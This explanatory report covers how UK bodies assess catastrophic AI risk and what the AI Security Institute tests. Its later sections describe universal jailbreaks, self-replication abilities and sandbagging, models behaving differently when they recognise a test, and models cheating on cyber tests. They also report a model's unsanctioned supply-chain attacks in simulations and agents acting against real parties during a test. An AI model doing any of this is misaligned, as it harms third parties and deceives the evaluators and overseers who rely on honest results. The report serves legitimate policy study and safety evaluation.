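# Which government bodies assess catastrophic AI risk, and how AI safety institutes inform them

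## How governments assess national risks and which bodies take part

A national risk assessment is a government's periodic comparison of the emergencies the country might face, usually by likelihood and impact. The resulting list is called a risk register, and some governments publish a shortened version. The practice is widespread, and the OECD's *National Risk Assessments* (2018) covers twenty OECD member countries. Lidén's 2021 essay, also titled *National Risk Assessments*, traces the practice to the early 2000s, when European security policy widened from military defence to civil protection. The UK and the Netherlands introduced public assessments in 2007 and 2008, and from 2015 the EU required its member states to submit a summary of theirs every three years.

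Before national risk assessments, police forces, disaster managers and industrial safety inspectors each handled the dangers in their own field. A national assessment puts those dangers on one scale, so that ministers can see where money is most needed. Risk in this sense depends on vulnerability and the ability to respond, as well as on the danger itself. Lidén's reasoning implies that a country on a geological fault may still have a low earthquake risk if little in it is vulnerable and its rescue services are good.

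Advanced AI was a late addition to national risk assessment and does not fit it well, because it is a technology that can worsen many emergencies and might cause some of its own. Several public bodies each assess part of the risk.

### From a scenario to a plan

Officials first have to decide that a risk, such as a pandemic, belongs on the list of national risks. In the UK, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government, consults ministries, scientists, universities and industry. According to its *Risk assessment methodology*, the aim is a representative range of risks to plan from, and officials accept that some possible emergencies will be missing.

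"A pandemic" is still too vague to score, because a mild strain of flu and a lethal new virus can both cause one but differ in likelihood and harm. The owners of the risk therefore write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is a severe but plausible version of the event. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a scenario for a pandemic from a pathogen nobody has yet identified, in which up to half the population falls ill and health and social care face several years of extra demand. Its river flooding scenario is a two-week event in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. These scenarios are not forecasts, and the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which follows a similar method for health hazards, explains that such a scenario is a considered view of how bad things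 could plausibly get and that the likeliest outcome may be much milder.

Assessors then estimate how likely the scenario is within a set number of years and how much it would harm people, services and the economy, among other things. The UK government puts the probability of its pandemic scenario at between 5 and 25% over five years and rates its impact as catastrophic, the highest level on its scale. The percentage applies only to the scenario as written, so a changed scenario needs a new estimate.

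For floods and diseases, assessors can use records and models. Terrorist and cyber attacks depend on people's decisions, so assessors weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine the three into one percentage. This lets them plot attacks and floods on the same chart. The UK assesses attacks only two years ahead because malicious threats change faster than natural ones. Panels of experts from inside and outside government challenge the results, and each score has a confidence rating.

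Every risk also needs a risk owner, the department or official accountable for assessing and preparing for it. In the UK, each risk has an owner from the start because owners produce the scores. Departments therefore score their own risks, which is one good reason to have outsiders challenge the scores.

The last step is planning, and the UK government's resilience action plan commits a lead department to planning for every risk in the national assessment. The Cabinet Office now shares the lead on emergencies that would spread through the whole system, such as a national power failure. In an update on its response to the COVID-19 inquiry, the government said departments still keep the planning work because they know their sectors, and because a second set of planners at the centre would leave companies unsure whom to deal with.

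A government can assess a risk correctly and still prepare poorly for it. Lidén notes that before 2020, the risk assessments of the UK, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Denmark all ranked a pandemic as the most serious type of risk to society. The UK government has since conceded in the action plan that it "was not as prepared as it should have been" for COVID-19.

In a 2012 study of the British, Dutch and Swiss assessments, which Lidén discusses, Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty warned that governments present these documents as objective even though the scores depend on political choices, limited information and uncertain science. This criticism is stronger when assessors have few past cases to count, and they have none for the gravest AI risks.

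This procedure suits acute risks, which are discrete emergencies. Chronic risks, such as climate change or antibiotic resistance, build over years, so there is no single event to score. The UK government classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk and assesses it by a separate method. It also requires those responsible for acute risks to show how chronic risks make them worse. For example, climate change makes floods more frequent, and AI makes cyber attacks faster and lets less skilled people launch them.

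### Four kinds of body

Central resilience units compare risks. They usually work closely with the head of government, as the Cabinet Office does. They maintain the common scales for scoring risks and press departments to submit their scores. They can tell ministers how a blackout compares with a heatwave, but they depend on the bodies responsible for each risk for detailed knowledge of it.

Technology ministries are responsible for AI policy. They handle AI legislation, deal with AI companies and, in many countries, control the budget of the institute that tests models. In the UK this ministry has been the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which by late 2023 had a Central AI Risk Function to monitor AI risks across government. The department has also been responsible for getting more people and firms to use AI, an aim it has had to reconcile with managing the risks.

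Intelligence agencies assess what hostile states, terrorists and criminals want to do and can do. Much of this work stays secret, though some agencies publish a version of it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources. Its May 2025 assessment of AI and the cyber threat uses a fixed scale that matches phrases such as "realistic possibility" to probability ranges. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes a joint assessment for all the agencies each year. Its *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) announced the latest edition in March, and *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) reports that the critical emerging technologies named in that edition are AI and quantum computing. Intelligence is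 difficult to fit into a national risk assessment. Lidén observes that military intelligence agencies tend to follow actual threats in real time, whereas risk assessments cover events that may never happen. According to Lidén, this difference and secrecy are among the reasons most European assessments leave out military risks.

AI safety or security institutes test models. The UK founded the first, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), in November 2023, around the time it hosted the first global summit on AI safety. It renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States set up a counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and other countries followed.

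The UK government explained why it needed an AI safety institute in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge, for example about weapons, that only a government can supply. The government said the institute would not be a regulator, certify any model as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. The institute would share its findings with policymakers, among others, and the paper named the Central AI Risk Function as one channel for doing so.

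Institutes elsewhere have different remits. Korea's includes loss of control, while CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). So what a government learns about a model depends partly on which risks it assigned its institute to study.

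### The vocabulary of testing

**Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. OpenAI's GPT-5 was frontier AI when it came out in 2025, but it no longer counts because newer models have overtaken it.

An **evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For instance, testers might give a model twenty practice computer networks with known flaws and count how many it breaks into. Evaluations can take place before or after a model's public release. Testing before release, called pre-deployment testing, requires access from the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than a hundred experts, reports that test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice and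 calls this the "evaluation gap". Evaluators can also underestimate what a system can do, a risk that AISI's founding paper lists as a research problem.

**Uplift** is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools. Suppose 10 of 100 novices can work out a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 30 of 100 can with a model's help. The uplift is 20 percentage points. The 10 who would have succeeded anyway do not count toward it, so a model's ability to answer dangerous questions does not by itself show uplift.

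To measure how much AI helps novices, researchers need to test people as well as models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had access to several large language models, among them OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with novices who had no AI, with human experts and with the models working alone. The tasks were computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity. A randomised trial is the strictest design because chance decides who gets the model, which keeps the keener or more skilled people from all ending up in one group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for such trials, lists ways the comparison can still go wrong. For example, people in the group without AI may secretly use a chatbot, or the developer may update the model during the trial.

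The same framework shows that organizations use the word "uplift" differently. The research institute RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, while AISI has tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, has used it for the change in performance from one version of a model to the next. Officials therefore can't treat "uplift" findings from all three as measures of the same thing.

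**Loss of control** occurs when AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct them. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) might copy itself to outside servers and keep running after its operators order it to stop.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares official definitions of loss of control, which differ in strictness. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. If the operators in the example tracked down every copy within a day, the event could meet the EU's definition but would probably not meet the report's. One policy practitioner, interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), called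 the concept "poorly defined to date". On a loose reading, even a chatbot that gets round one of its own restrictions would count. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, has proposed three grades: deviations, which do harm below the level of a national emergency; bounded loss of control, which is severe and difficult but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent.

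For a risk assessor this is the pandemic problem again. "Loss of control" has no likelihood until somebody writes down which version they mean.

### Four documents about one attack

These bodies produce four kinds of document that are easy to confuse. A cyber attack on a water company brings out the differences.

An AI institute would provide a model evaluation. Its staff might build a replica of the network that runs a water company's pumps and record how far a model gets in breaking into it. The result would show how that model performed under those conditions, but not whether anyone wants to attack a water company.

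That question belongs in an intelligence assessment. Analysts judge which states or criminal groups are interested in water systems, how skilled they are, and perhaps whether they have begun to use AI. Their evidence may be fragmentary, and perhaps only a few readers see all of it.

In 2026, the UK added an entry to its National Risk Register for a cyber attack on a water company's control systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the scenario: an attacker plants destructive software in those systems, the company loses sight and control of its network, and recovery takes several months. The entry rates the likelihood at 5 to 25% and the impact as moderate, a band that covers up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. It covers such attacks regardless of who carries them out or what tools they use,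 so AI can raise the likelihood but is not listed separately.

An emergency plan for an attack on the water supply assumes the attack has happened. Planners must decide who will deliver water by tanker, how hospitals and care homes will stay open, and when to consider evacuating the area. Most of this would be the same after a burst water main, and the UK government deliberately plans for the consequences that different emergencies share.

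Findings do not automatically carry over from one document to the next. An institute may discover that a new model breaks into the replica network far more often than its predecessor did, but the register entry will not change unless the risk owner receives that result and works out how it affects the likelihood of an attack.

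## The United Kingdom's risk registers and the owners of AI risk

The UK government publicly names the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero to lead the response to a nationwide electricity grid failure, but it is much harder to name the department that would answer for an AI system that escaped its operators' control. Officials keep their scenarios for that event in an unpublished list, separate from the main national assessment. In July 2026 the government abolished the department responsible for the list.

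### The classified assessment, the public register and the chronic risks

The main assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. The National Risk Register is the public version, written mostly for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and lists 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. The government omits some highly sensitive risks from the public version or does not list them individually, so a risk with no entry there may still have one in the classified assessment.

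Officials now update the classified assessment on a rolling basis, and the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first public edition to draw on that process.

The UK government published a third document, the *Chronic risks analysis*, in July 2025. It was the government's first dedicated assessment of medium and long-term risks, and it covers 26 of them under seven themes. AI comes under technology and cyber security, alongside the growing reliance on digital platforms.

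The COBR Directorate in the Cabinet Office runs the system. COBR stands for the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers and officials meet in a crisis. The government formed the directorate in 2025 by merging its long-term resilience team with its crisis response team, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report on the plan of that name. The Cabinet Office worked on the Chronic Risks Analysis with the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence.

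Dame Angela Eagle, then the Security Minister, told a House of Lords committee in July 2026 that ministers oversee this work through a resilience sub-committee of the National Security Council. Her job was split between the Cabinet Office and the Home Office, according to the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026).

### How a department scores its risks

The COBR Directorate looks after the method, but the risk owners produce the scores. These are the lead government departments with day-to-day responsibility for an issue or sector. Expert panels, each led by an independent chair, review the results.

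The UK government's guide to the 2026 register sets out the two scales:

| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | more than 25% | catastrophic |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited |
| 1 | less than 0.2% | minor |

Departments score likelihood and impact separately. A national power failure, for example, has a low likelihood but a catastrophic impact. Likelihood is assessed over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for attacks. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, people's behaviour, security, the international order and the environment.

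The likelihood bands are wide. If AI tripled the probability of a cyber attack from 6% to 18%, the attack would still score 4 for likelihood. The published chart would show no change, even if the department had fully accounted for the new evidence.

New analysis can still change a risk's score without any disaster. In the 2026 edition, the government raised the impact of a water supply failure to catastrophic because further work had shown much greater effects on essential services than it had expected. New entries often follow real events. The government added "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, and a cyber attack on water infrastructure after reports of such attacks. A precedent isn't essential, though, since the pandemic entry involves an unidentified pathogen.

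Loss of control would be hard to score by this method. Officials would estimate its likelihood over five years if they treated it as an accident, or over two years if they treated it as an attack, in which case they would have to judge the intent of software. They would also have to choose one version of the event, such as one of Apollo Research's three grades. That requirement may ease, because the Cabinet Office is reviewing the method, partly to consider several scenarios for one risk, and plans to introduce changes from 2027.

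The government can specify which department leads on an acute risk. In a written statement to the Commons on 17 December 2025, the then Prime Minister, Keir Starmer (2025), moved responsibility for severe space weather from the energy department to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and put DSIT in charge of coordinating preparations across government. No comparable statement about AI loss of control appears to exist.

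### AI as a chronic risk

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 25 February, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the government kept all the risks in the register under review, and that AI was in the 2025 register as a chronic risk and formed part of the Chronic Risks Analysis. He did not say whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios.

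The next edition appeared less than five months later. In its guide, the government announced new entries on data infrastructure, interference in democracy, the criminal justice system and the gas network, as well as the two on water and digital failure. It announced none on loss of control and still classified AI as a chronic risk.

The register has excluded chronic risks since 2023. After a two-year review, the Cabinet Office (2023) restricted its assessment to discrete events that might need an emergency response, to make it as usable as possible for emergency planners. It left chronic risks to "ongoing policy and operational work".

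The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* gives a second reason. Officials judged that estimates of probability and impact work less well for risks that last for years and affect whole systems. Instead, they gathered published evidence, had experts challenge it, held workshops on how each risk might develop, and then mapped which chronic and acute risks were likely to affect one another.

Both reasons are sound for many of AI's possible effects. The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis concentrates on frontier AI, and many of its concerns are gradual: biased decisions, the displacement of workers, a smaller tax base, greater energy use and the concentration of power in a few technology companies. Nobody could give a sensible five-year probability for "AI disrupts employment" without first defining it much more narrowly.

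In the same entry, officials also linked AI to emergencies. They wrote that frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons" and could help people mount more sophisticated cyber attacks. They warned that easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could help less skilled attackers. They did not mention loss of control. The closest they came was to remark that rapid advances may outpace safety measures.

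It gives no likelihood, impact score or reasonable worst-case scenario, and names no lead department. It lists AISI among its example mitigations, though the government warns that these examples may not represent current policy.

The entry is also a poor guide to the present, because it was written in the first half of 2025 and AI changes from month to month. The government described the whole analysis as a snapshot and promised a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which can run until 2029. A department can rescore an acute risk in the meantime.

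### What the chronic label changes

Each risk in the classified assessment has a lead department with duties for managing it. Eagle told the Commons in June 2026 that the assessment "embeds clear accountability for lead Government Departments across all risks", according to Westminster Brief's *National Resilience Planning* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* likewise applies the lead department principle to every risk in the assessment. The government assesses chronic risks in a separate document, and nothing published extends the same guarantee to them. A department may well be working hard on a chronic risk, but it has no published obligation to write a worst case for that risk and plan against it.

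The lack of a scenario also affects how the government checks its own preparedness. Its internal National Capabilities Assessment compares what it could do in an emergency with what its worst-case scenarios would demand, so a danger with no scenario adds nothing to those demands. In 2026 the assessment covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team tried to find fault with the results.

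The register gives planners an event to prepare for, whereas the Chronic Risks Analysis gives them instructions for a workshop. In the workshop, they pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short stories about how these might combine to affect their organisation. They then follow one story up to twenty years ahead. In the government's example, AI-designed ransomware spreads while firms fail to find enough skilled staff to defend themselves. The exercise is a reasonable way to get people to question their assumptions, but it doesn't give a hospital an estimate of how many days of disruption to expect.

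One answer is that AI mostly worsens existing emergencies, as climate change worsens floods. Those emergencies, including cyber and biological attacks, already have owners who must take AI into account. The government's general preparations for a loss of power or telecommunications would also help, whatever the cause.

This answer works for misuse of AI by people but much less well for loss of control, which has no equivalent of the flood entry. If an AI agent copied itself to outside servers and went on attacking them, that would be an event with a starting date, and it might need an emergency response within hours. General plans for blackouts don't settle some of the decisions this would require, such as who may tell the owner of a data centre to cut the power, or how to establish that the last copy had stopped.

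The rule that makes owners of acute risks account for chronic ones also misses loss of control, because it covers chronic risks "as set out in the Chronic Risks Analysis", which does not include loss of control. An owner who followed the rule exactly would consider attackers who use AI but could leave out AI systems that act against their operators' wishes.

Low probability would not justify leaving it out either. The register's scoring method has a band for events with less than a 0.2% chance of happening, although Jarvis (2025), in an answer about climate tipping points in *Climate Change*, described the register as covering emergencies "likely to occur over the next two-five years". The stronger objection to an entry is that assessors have so little to base a number on, but the method already allows a low confidence rating in such cases. "Chronic" is a defensible label for AI as a whole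 but a poor fit for a sudden loss of control.

### The AI Risk Register

In his February 2026 answer, Jarvis also wrote that DSIT kept a separate AI risk register covering "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK", across national security, defence, the economy and society. He added that the register included loss-of-control scenarios. His answer is the clearest public evidence that the government has written such scenarios down.

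The register was by then more than two years old. Both the register and the team that keeps it, DSIT's Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF), date from 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of September 2024, the minister Feryal Clark (2024) said the register's purpose was to help the government track individual risks and reduce their likelihood and impact.

Earlier that year, one of her Conservative predecessors, Saqib Bhatti (2024), had explained how the work was divided in another answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*. CAIRF owned and managed the register, carried out a central risk assessment, monitored the risks listed and identified "relevant risk owners across government". DSIT took charge of measures that involved several departments.

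So CAIRF was responsible for the list, but other departments could own individual risks on it. For example, if CAIRF recorded that a model might help someone make a weapon, a department with a security brief could be responsible for preparing for that. The government has not made public which department, if any, owned the loss-of-control scenarios.

The government once intended to publish the register. In early 2024 an MP followed up Bhatti's answer by asking how many risks DSIT had identified and how many it had put on the register. The reply is reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. It contained no number, but it included a promise, first made in a white paper, to publish the register, starting in spring 2024.

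A general election brought in a new government that July. In December a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would go ahead with the register its predecessor had announced. The science minister, Lord Vallance (2024, *Artificial Intelligence*), confirmed that the register existed and said the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks, but he did not promise to publish it. The government does not appear to have released a public version since.

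As a result, nobody outside government can see how many risks the register contains, how officials score them or whether they use the same scales as the national assessment. Outsiders also can't tell whether its loss-of-control scenarios describe an agent that resists shutdown for a few hours or a permanent loss of human control, and the two would call for very different preparations. The government hasn't published how often CAIRF updates the entries or which minister, if any, approves them.

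The link to the central assessment is just as unclear. Jarvis described the National Risk Register and the AI register one after the other in the same answer without connecting them, and none of the earlier answers mentions a procedure for moving a risk from one to the other. Officials presumably talk to each other, and CAIRF's entries could well inform what other departments write about AI in their own assessments. But no public rule requires that a serious enough finding in the AI register go to the COBR Directorate, or that the directorate respond to it.

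Some secrecy is easy to justify, since a detailed account of how AI could help an attacker might itself help one. The government already handles this problem for other risks by keeping the full assessment secret and publishing a register with the most sensitive material removed. It could do the same for AI risks.

### After DSIT

The government abolished DSIT in a wider reorganisation in July 2026. According to the government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office takes over responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI. The renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade takes on science and innovation, and an enlarged culture department takes on telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service.

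The fact sheet does not mention CAIRF or the AI risk register. This may only be because the document is short, since it also omits severe space weather, which Starmer had assigned to DSIT only seven months before.

Later documents leave the question open. Two weeks after the announcement, the Commons science committee complained that it was still unclear where DSIT's civil servants would go, Times Higher Education reported in *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*. On 8 September, nearly seven weeks after the announcement, the Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* still encouraged departments to log their AI risks and share the log with DSIT's CAIRF team. The team may have carried on under its old name, or the line may have been out of date.

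The Cabinet Office is the most likely new owner of AI risk, because it now has the AI strategy role. But the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, serves in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed its letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to him at both. There appears to be no public statement of who now keeps the AI risk register or who leads on its loss-of-control scenarios.

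AISI can supply evidence about a model, but no published document makes it the owner of a national risk. Ministers sometimes talk as if it were. When a peer asked Eagle in July how the government was responding to cyber risks made worse by AI, she said in part that the government was dealing with "the Anthropic AI threat" through the institute.

Under the Cabinet Office's guidance on lead departments, if it were unclear who should lead the response to an AI emergency, the Cabinet Office would advise the Prime Minister on the choice and coordinate the response itself until a department took over. The guidance describes such cases as rare. The rule applies once an emergency has begun, which is too late to start on the worst-case scenario and the plan that a lead department would have prepared in advance.

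## What the UK AI Security Institute tests and who receives its findings

If a department writes a worst-case scenario for an AI emergency, much of the technical evidence will probably come from AISI. Companies let its staff test models before public release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off.

### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023. The government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million and three jobs: to research the safety of advanced AI, find new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen the country's AI capabilities. In November 2023 the government made the safety team a permanent institute and left the other two jobs with the technology ministry. The government promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade,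 as long as the need continued.

By February 2024, AISI had hired 23 researchers in about four months and begun pre-deployment testing. Its technical team grew to more than 30 people that May. On 12 October 2026, the minister for AI said in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026).

AISI has found it easier to recruit specialists than to get them into secret meetings. Peter Wallich, formerly the institute's senior AI risk manager, told GovInsider (*Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*) that slow and restrictive security clearance can stop experts who haven't lived long in the UK from sharing what they know in classified settings. AISI might therefore be unable to send the scientist best suited to give a briefing.

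In 2023 the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from advances in AI. It now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks.

### Biology and chemistry

Many of AISI's published numbers come from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which covers two years of tests on more than 30 unnamed AI systems. AISI normally ran each task ten times on each model, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

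The simplest test is a written exam. AISI has two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one on chemistry and one on biology, covering topics such as experimental design. As a baseline, experts with PhDs or similar professional experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. In 2022, models scored about 40% below the experts in biology. By 2025, the best scored about 60% above them, for a mark of roughly 61%.

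AISI also sets longer tasks, because a model that does well in an exam may still give poor guidance in a laboratory. The model writes a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure, and other AI models mark it out of ten. A mark below five means the protocol lacks something essential. Researchers tried some protocols in a laboratory to check the marking. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024.

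To measure uplift, AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for viral recovery, a procedure for obtaining live virus. Some could use frontier models and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have.

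That is a large effect on writing instructions, but following them takes equipment, materials and manual skill. AISI has also run studies in real laboratories, and reported that novices could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help. Those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The advice may have helped them, or the more diligent participants may just have asked more questions.

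A laboratory novice also needs to know what to do when an experiment goes wrong. By late 2025, every frontier model AISI tested was better than human experts at answering troubleshooting questions, and the best scored almost 90% higher. Some models could also diagnose problems from photographs, such as images of bacteria in a dish. Models were much worse at designing plasmids, the small rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. They could find the right sequences in online databases but often failed to join them in the right order.

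### Safeguards

A model that could help someone make a weapon is less dangerous if it reliably refuses to. AISI tests this by posing as an attacker and looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. By December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested.

An expert at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made one leading AI system answer questions about biological misuse. The same kind of attack on another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new technique. AISI estimated that the second attack took about forty times as long, and expected a novice to need far longer than its experts.

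This is good evidence that companies can improve their safeguards when they try, but it comes from only two systems and concerns biology, the area companies defend best. Basic jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems, and requests outside biology were often easier to get through. AISI also found that safeguards did not automatically improve as models became more capable, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

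Expert hours may also become a poor measure of protection, because attackers with automated tools would need less skill of their own. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Open-weight models are even harder to protect. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and cheaply train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. One alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this filtering worked well for open-weight protein models, though further training might undo it.

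### Autonomy and loss of control

AISI tests for abilities that an AI system would need to escape human oversight, because it can't stage a real loss of control.

One of these is self-replication, which AISI tests with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The model would have to obtain its own weights and some computing power, install itself on the new machines and keep the copy running. The tasks include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

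A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four only about 13% of the time if the stages were independent, so a 60% score doesn't mean a 60% chance of escape. The models were also weaker at the later stages, the tasks were simplified, and a real escape would have to go unnoticed. In 2025, AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions.

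A model might also deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when told to. To see whether they did it unprompted, AISI used an automated search of more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about failing on purpose. In a few cases, though, models recognised that they were in a test and behaved differently. The search could find only intentions that a model had written down, so it is weaker evidence about models that don't write down such reasoning.

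These tests mostly measure what models can do, but the evidence on what they tend to do changed in 2026. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Before then, agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of AISI's own cyber tests, according to its *Incident Report*.

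That incident also led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in a post, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its work. It had tightened controls on internet access, started to monitor tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them. The tighter controls involve a trade-off, because an agent without internet access lacks tools that a human attacker would have.

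### Cyber attacks

AISI's basic cyber test is a collection of short, separate exercises. In each one, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. AISI grades the exercises by the experience a person would need to solve them. The full collection has 96, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the make-up of a 70-task version for comparing models over time:

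| Level | Human experience required | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | technical background, little cyber security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

In late 2023, models succeeded at apprentice tasks less than 9% of the time. Two years later the best averaged 50%, and a model had completed an expert task for the first time. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time. AISI had given it a much larger budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so both the larger budget and a better model contributed to the increase.

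AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it calculated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. Once a model solves every task, the test can't measure how much better it is than earlier models or how much later models improve on it.

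Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in July 2026 AISI found that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic took shortcuts or broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of their cyber test runs. A model that gets the flag by a forbidden route hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure, but its willingness to ignore instructions is relevant to the risk of loss of control.

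How soon these abilities become available without safeguards also matters to network defenders. In its July study, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI did not yet know whether open-weight developers could match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

### One evaluation from start to finish

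Real attackers have to combine many skills over hours or days. Short exercises can't test whether a model can do this, so AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. Its test of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a well-documented example.

AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the simulation doesn't test whether a model could break in from outside.

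The staff then directed Mythos Preview to attack, giving it ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. A run of that size cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16. Counting steps shows progress that a pass-or-fail score would hide, since Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that completed no steps.

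Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model whose true rate was anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly succeed three times in ten. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded six times in ten. Judging by this test range alone, the improvement could have been luck, but the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never finished.

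In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. The test range had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. In the published account, AISI advised readers to install security updates, control who has access and keep good logs, and pointed them to a certification scheme run by the NCSC.

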